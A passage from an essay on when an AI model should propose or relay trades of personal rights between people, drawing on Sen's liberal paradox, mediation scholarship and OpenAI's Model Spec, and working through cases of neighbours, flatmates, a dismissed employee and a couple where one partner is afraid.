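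A third position, built on Sen's work, permits only trades that do not rest on nosy preferences. It goes further than Sen, who doubted only that people would want trades based on such preferences. The case for it is that personal liberty depends partly on people minding their own business. An assistant that offered Alice a say over Bob's walls would reward her for caring about them, and doing this for millions of people might make such preferences more common. But the rule would forbid the harmless exchange of house colours even if both neighbours wanted it. Because Sen's conflict can't arise without nosy preferences, the assistant also couldn't be used to resolve the paradox under this rule.

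The remaining position is that an assistant should never propose a rights trade, because it can't see who is standing beside the person typing and often lacks information about who is entitled to what. A flat rule is easy to understand, and it prevents anyone from manipulating the assistant into suggesting a bad bargain. But it also rules out every good bargain that people would not have found alone. The rule is also less safe than it looks, since an assistant that follows it may still relay other people's offers, including Dan's.

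### The quarrel among human mediators

Human mediators have argued for decades about whether they should propose terms. The law professor Leonard Riskin distinguished facilitative mediators, who help the parties talk and find their own solution, from evaluative mediators, who assess the legal claims, predict what a court would do, propose a settlement and push the parties to accept it.

Kovach and Love (1996) argued in *"Evaluative" Mediation Is An Oxymoron* that none of this belongs in mediation. They tell of a shipping company's general counsel who travelled from New York to Florida hoping to settle a multimillion-dollar dispute with a union. The mediator, a federal magistrate, warned in front of both sides that the company had no chance on appeal. The union stopped making concessions, and the general counsel left in disgust. The company won completely in court several years later, after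 spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on legal fees.

According to Kovach and Love, a mediator's assessment always favours one side. The parties then try to win over the mediator when they should be working on the problem together. Unlike judges, mediators have no legal standards to guide their evaluations. Kovach and Love also blame the courts, which often measure mediation programmes by how many cases settle.

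These objections are stronger against predicting a legal result than against proposing a trade. The magistrate did damage by predicting the result of an appeal, but asking about swapping red for yellow involves no prediction and need not favour either neighbour. Facilitative mediators also assume that the parties can devise better solutions than an outsider could. That is less convincing when the parties aren't speaking and only the assistant knows what both of them want. Still, the assistant should ask each neighbour for ideas first, because its own proposal may stop them from looking for something better.

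Proposing a trade also narrows the problem. Riskin classified mediators by how broadly they define the dispute, as well as by how much they evaluate. As Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness* (2013) explains, a mediator with a narrow focus might ask how much one party should pay the other, while one with a broad focus might ask how to improve conditions in a whole community or industry. An assistant that suggests an exchange of colours treats the quarrel as one about paint. If Alice and Bob could repair their relationship, they might no longer care about each other's walls.

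The same Kluwer post cites a study by Wall and Chan-Serafin which suggests that cases were less likely to settle when mediators switched styles. The switch may not be the cause, since mediators may switch because talks are already failing. But people do need to know what to expect, which is why Kovach and Love want separate names for facilitation and evaluation. Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, however, argues that the two models mislead people and notes that Riskin criticised his own scheme.

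For an assistant, the more useful boundary is between proposing a trade and recommending it. An assistant that asks Alice whether she would accept an exchange lets her judge her own interests, but if it tells her she should accept, it is acting as her adviser while also serving Bob. The American Bar Association's ethics committee draws a similar line for lawyers who mediate. Pressing Alice to accept is even worse than recommending it, because pressure works by wearing people down.

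### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms. A model that mediates would therefore have reason to consider the other neighbours on the street and to follow the standards that human mediators set for themselves.

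OpenAI's new Model Spec gives some support to proposing trades. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants its model to check with users when it sees a new opportunity they might want. The model may also raise overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of their choice as "a decision the user has already made". So it could ask Alice about the exchange, but could not order the paint for her. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a related principle from September 2025, which compares an agent to a consultant who may do only what the client has agreed to.

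These instructions concern what one user wants, and they are hard to apply when two users disagree. In the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the chain of command puts OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's above a user's. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, which makes sense when one person changes her mind. But suppose Alice tells a shared assistant never to discuss the colour of her house, and Bob then tells it to ask what she would accept in return for making the house red. Read literally, the rule lets Bob cancel Alice's instruction because his came later, and the chain of command doesn't rank one user against another. Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version.

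The software makes this worse. Yang and colleagues explain that current interfaces put messages from different people into a single "user" role, so the model receives them as if they came from one person. A common training method has a similar limitation. It reduces people's preferences between pairs of answers to a single score, which blends different people's wishes together. The model therefore has trouble telling a gain for everyone from a gain for one person at another's expense.

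A developer can fix part of the problem, because OpenAI's rules rank the developer's instructions above those of both users. The developer could label each message with its sender's name and tell the model that neither neighbour may cancel what the other has said about their own rights. The model might not follow these instructions reliably. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

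Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Good character may help a model notice that Carol is afraid when no rule mentions her situation. But before Alice and Bob confide in an assistant, they also need to know what it will do with what they tell it, and they can learn more about that from a published rule than from a description of the assistant's character.

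### The checks in order

An assistant can turn the argument's premises into a series of checks. The first five come before it mentions a deal, because just asking about one can do harm.

| Check | Premise | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can each person refuse without fear of the other? | Free consent | Do not propose the deal or pass it on |
| 2. May the holder give up this right? | The right can be waived | Do not propose |
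| 3. Is each side giving up something it was entitled to keep? | Free consent, measured from the moral baseline | Do not propose, and explain what one side already owes the other |
| 4. Would the result be acceptable if everyone in this position said yes? | No harm to outsiders | Do not propose if the harm is serious |
| 5. Is the assistant free of any stake in the answer? | A faithful mediator | Do not propose, but deliver an offer in the name of whoever made it |
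| 6. Could both sides keep the deal without spying on private life? | The deal can be kept | Change the terms, or warn both that nobody will check |
| 7. Is the likely gain worth the trouble of bargaining? | Bargaining can find the deal | Use simple fixed terms, or drop a trivial deal |
| 8. Does each person want this exchange, compared with what would really happen without it? | Both prefer the deal | Ask once, and treat a refusal as final |
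| 9. Does each person understand the terms? | Informed consent | Explain again, allow more time or suggest outside advice |

An assistant should reject a proposal that fails any of the first five checks, while failing one of the last four usually calls for safeguards. Check 8 may call for either response. If the assistant is unsure what Alice wants, it should ask her, but if she refuses, no safeguard can replace her agreement. If the assistant knows that one side has invented a threat, it should drop the deal without asking.

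An assistant can sometimes help with a trade that it shouldn't propose. Bob's offer to keep his dog indoors fails check 3, so the assistant shouldn't suggest that trade, but it can pass on the offer with a reminder of what Bob already owes Alice. The case is different when one person fears the other, because even passing on the offer may help one person control the other.

The assistant will often be unsure whether a trade passes the check. For a minor trade, such as one over paint, it is enough that nothing suggests a problem, but if someone may badly need the right later, the assistant should have positive evidence that the trade passes. The assistant can suggest a small, reversible trade without being asked, but it should wait for the right-holder to ask before proposing terms for anything more serious.

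Each of the four positions gives a different answer in at least one of the following cases.

| Case | Every mutual gain | Only on request | No nosy preferences | Never propose | The nine checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, quiet for money | Propose | Propose if one asks | Propose | Stay silent | Propose with safeguards |
| Flatmates, guests and reading | Propose the swap | Propose if one asks | Propose terms for guests at most | Stay silent | Propose terms for guests only |
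| Employee, waiver of a claim | Propose | Propose if the employer asks | Propose | Pass on an offer | Deliver the offer as the employer's |
| Couple, one partner afraid | Propose if both say they agree | Propose if Dan asks | Refuse | Pass on Dan's demand | Refuse to take part |

### Neighbours who could trade quiet for money

Suppose Alice has played the drums until eleven every night for a year. She would stop at nine for £30 a month, and Bob, who gets up early, would pay up to £80. He tells the assistant that he can't sleep.

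The contractual view and the nosy-preference rule both favour proposing a trade, since Bob's concern is his own sleep. If the assistant acts only on request, it has to decide whether a complaint about sleep is a request for a trade. Bob has asked for help, so telling him he could offer to pay seems a fair answer. If an assistant should never propose trades, it could tell him about the local noise rules but would leave him to think of payment himself.

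This case passes the first five checks fairly easily, but check 3 may change the terms. If the council already requires quiet after ten, Bob should pay only for the hour between nine and ten. Check 4 is a reason for some caution, because some people would take up the drums to get paid if every noisy neighbour could expect a payment. Alice has been playing for a year, so she probably didn't start for that reason.

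The assistant should then ask Bob whether it may approach Alice, since doing so will reveal that her drumming bothers him. If he agrees, it can propose a one-month trial and ask each of them to suggest a price. Bob can hear whether she has stopped, so nobody has to monitor her. If Alice says her evenings are not for sale, the assistant should go back to Bob with other ideas, such as earplugs or a different bedroom.

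### Flatmates who could trade control over guests and reading

Erin and Fay share a flat. Fay's boyfriend stays over on weeknights and uses the only bathroom while Erin is getting ready for work. Erin also thinks Fay should leave him. Fay can't stand the political magazine Erin reads. Both would accept a trade in which Erin decides who visits Fay and Fay decides what Erin reads.

On the contractual view, the assistant should propose the swap, waiting for one of them to ask if it acts only on request. Under the nosy-preference rule, it has to separate Erin's two reasons for disliking the visits. Her need for the bathroom concerns her own life, but her opinion of the boyfriend does not, so the rule would allow terms about mornings but not a general veto over Fay's guests. It would also exclude the magazine from the trade.

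The checks lead to much the same result, for more practical reasons. Nothing suggests that either flatmate is afraid, and people may agree to restrict their guests. But a permanent transfer of control would let Erin ban Fay's family next year, so the assistant should suggest a limited waiver at most. The two halves of the swap also differ under check 6. Erin would notice a guest at breakfast, but Fay could find out what Erin reads in bed only by searching her room or phone, so Erin could keep reading in secret and still get a free bathroom.

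The assistant can propose that the boyfriend stay only at weekends in return for something Fay wants and can see for herself, such as Erin keeping her magazines out of the living room. This trade covers how they use the shared space and leaves Erin free to read what she likes. If Erin and Fay raise the original swap themselves, the assistant can answer questions about it, but should tell them that it will not check what anyone reads.

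### An employee whose employer runs the assistant

A company dismisses an employee, and the assistant on its staff website offers her $5,000 if she waives any claim of age discrimination. She may have a claim worth far more. Neither side has a nosy preference, so the nosy-preference rule allows the proposal. The contractual view also allows it if she would be glad to have the money. Requiring the assistant to wait for a request would not protect her, because the employer has already made one.

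The proposal fails check 5 because the assistant belongs to one side, and its instructions may reflect that in ways the employee can't see. Under the chain of command in the 2025 Spec, an employer that builds such an assistant is the developer, so the employer's instructions outrank hers. OpenAI warns that users may not know about a developer's messages and that users and developers may have different goals. If the assistant tells her in a friendly tone that $5,000 is a good result, she may mistake a negotiating tactic for advice.

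The company is still entitled to make her an offer. The assistant may deliver it if it tells her plainly that the offer comes from the company, that the assistant works for the company, and that she should take the papers to her own lawyer. It should give her all the time the law allows to consider the offer. If she asks whether her claim is strong, it should refer her to the lawyer and not try to reassure her.

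Those who think an assistant should never propose a rights trade would accept it delivering a company's offer too, but a company could easily abuse that distinction. If the company lets its software choose whom to approach and how much to offer, then calls the result "the company's offer", the assistant has in effect made the proposal. A named person at the company should set the terms and answer for them. The assistant should also never select employees for an offer because they confided a grievance to it, since that would make their request for help a reason to buy their silence.

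### A couple in which one partner is afraid

Dan has asked the assistant to record his agreement with Carol about her friends and her phone, and she has confirmed that she wants it. On the contractual view, an assistant that believes them both would propose the deal. It would also do so if it proposed deals only on request, since Dan has asked.

The nosy-preference rule blocks this agreement only because Dan's wish happens to concern Carol's friendships. If he instead proposed that she pay her wages into his account while he paid the rent, his preference would be about his own money, and the rule would allow the agreement. Even an assistant that never proposes trades might still relay his demand to her.

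The agreement fails check 1, so the assistant should not propose it, pass it on or record it. It should refuse all agreements of this kind, so that Dan has no reason to blame Carol.

Because the assistant can't reliably distinguish Carol and Dan from a happy couple, it has to give happy couples the same answer. Suppose 19 out of 20 couples who ask for such an agreement would each gain 2 from it, and one partner in the remaining couple would suffer a harm of 100. The chance of a good result is 95 percent, below the 98 percent threshold calculated earlier. The happy couples lose little, because they can make the same arrangement by talking to each other.
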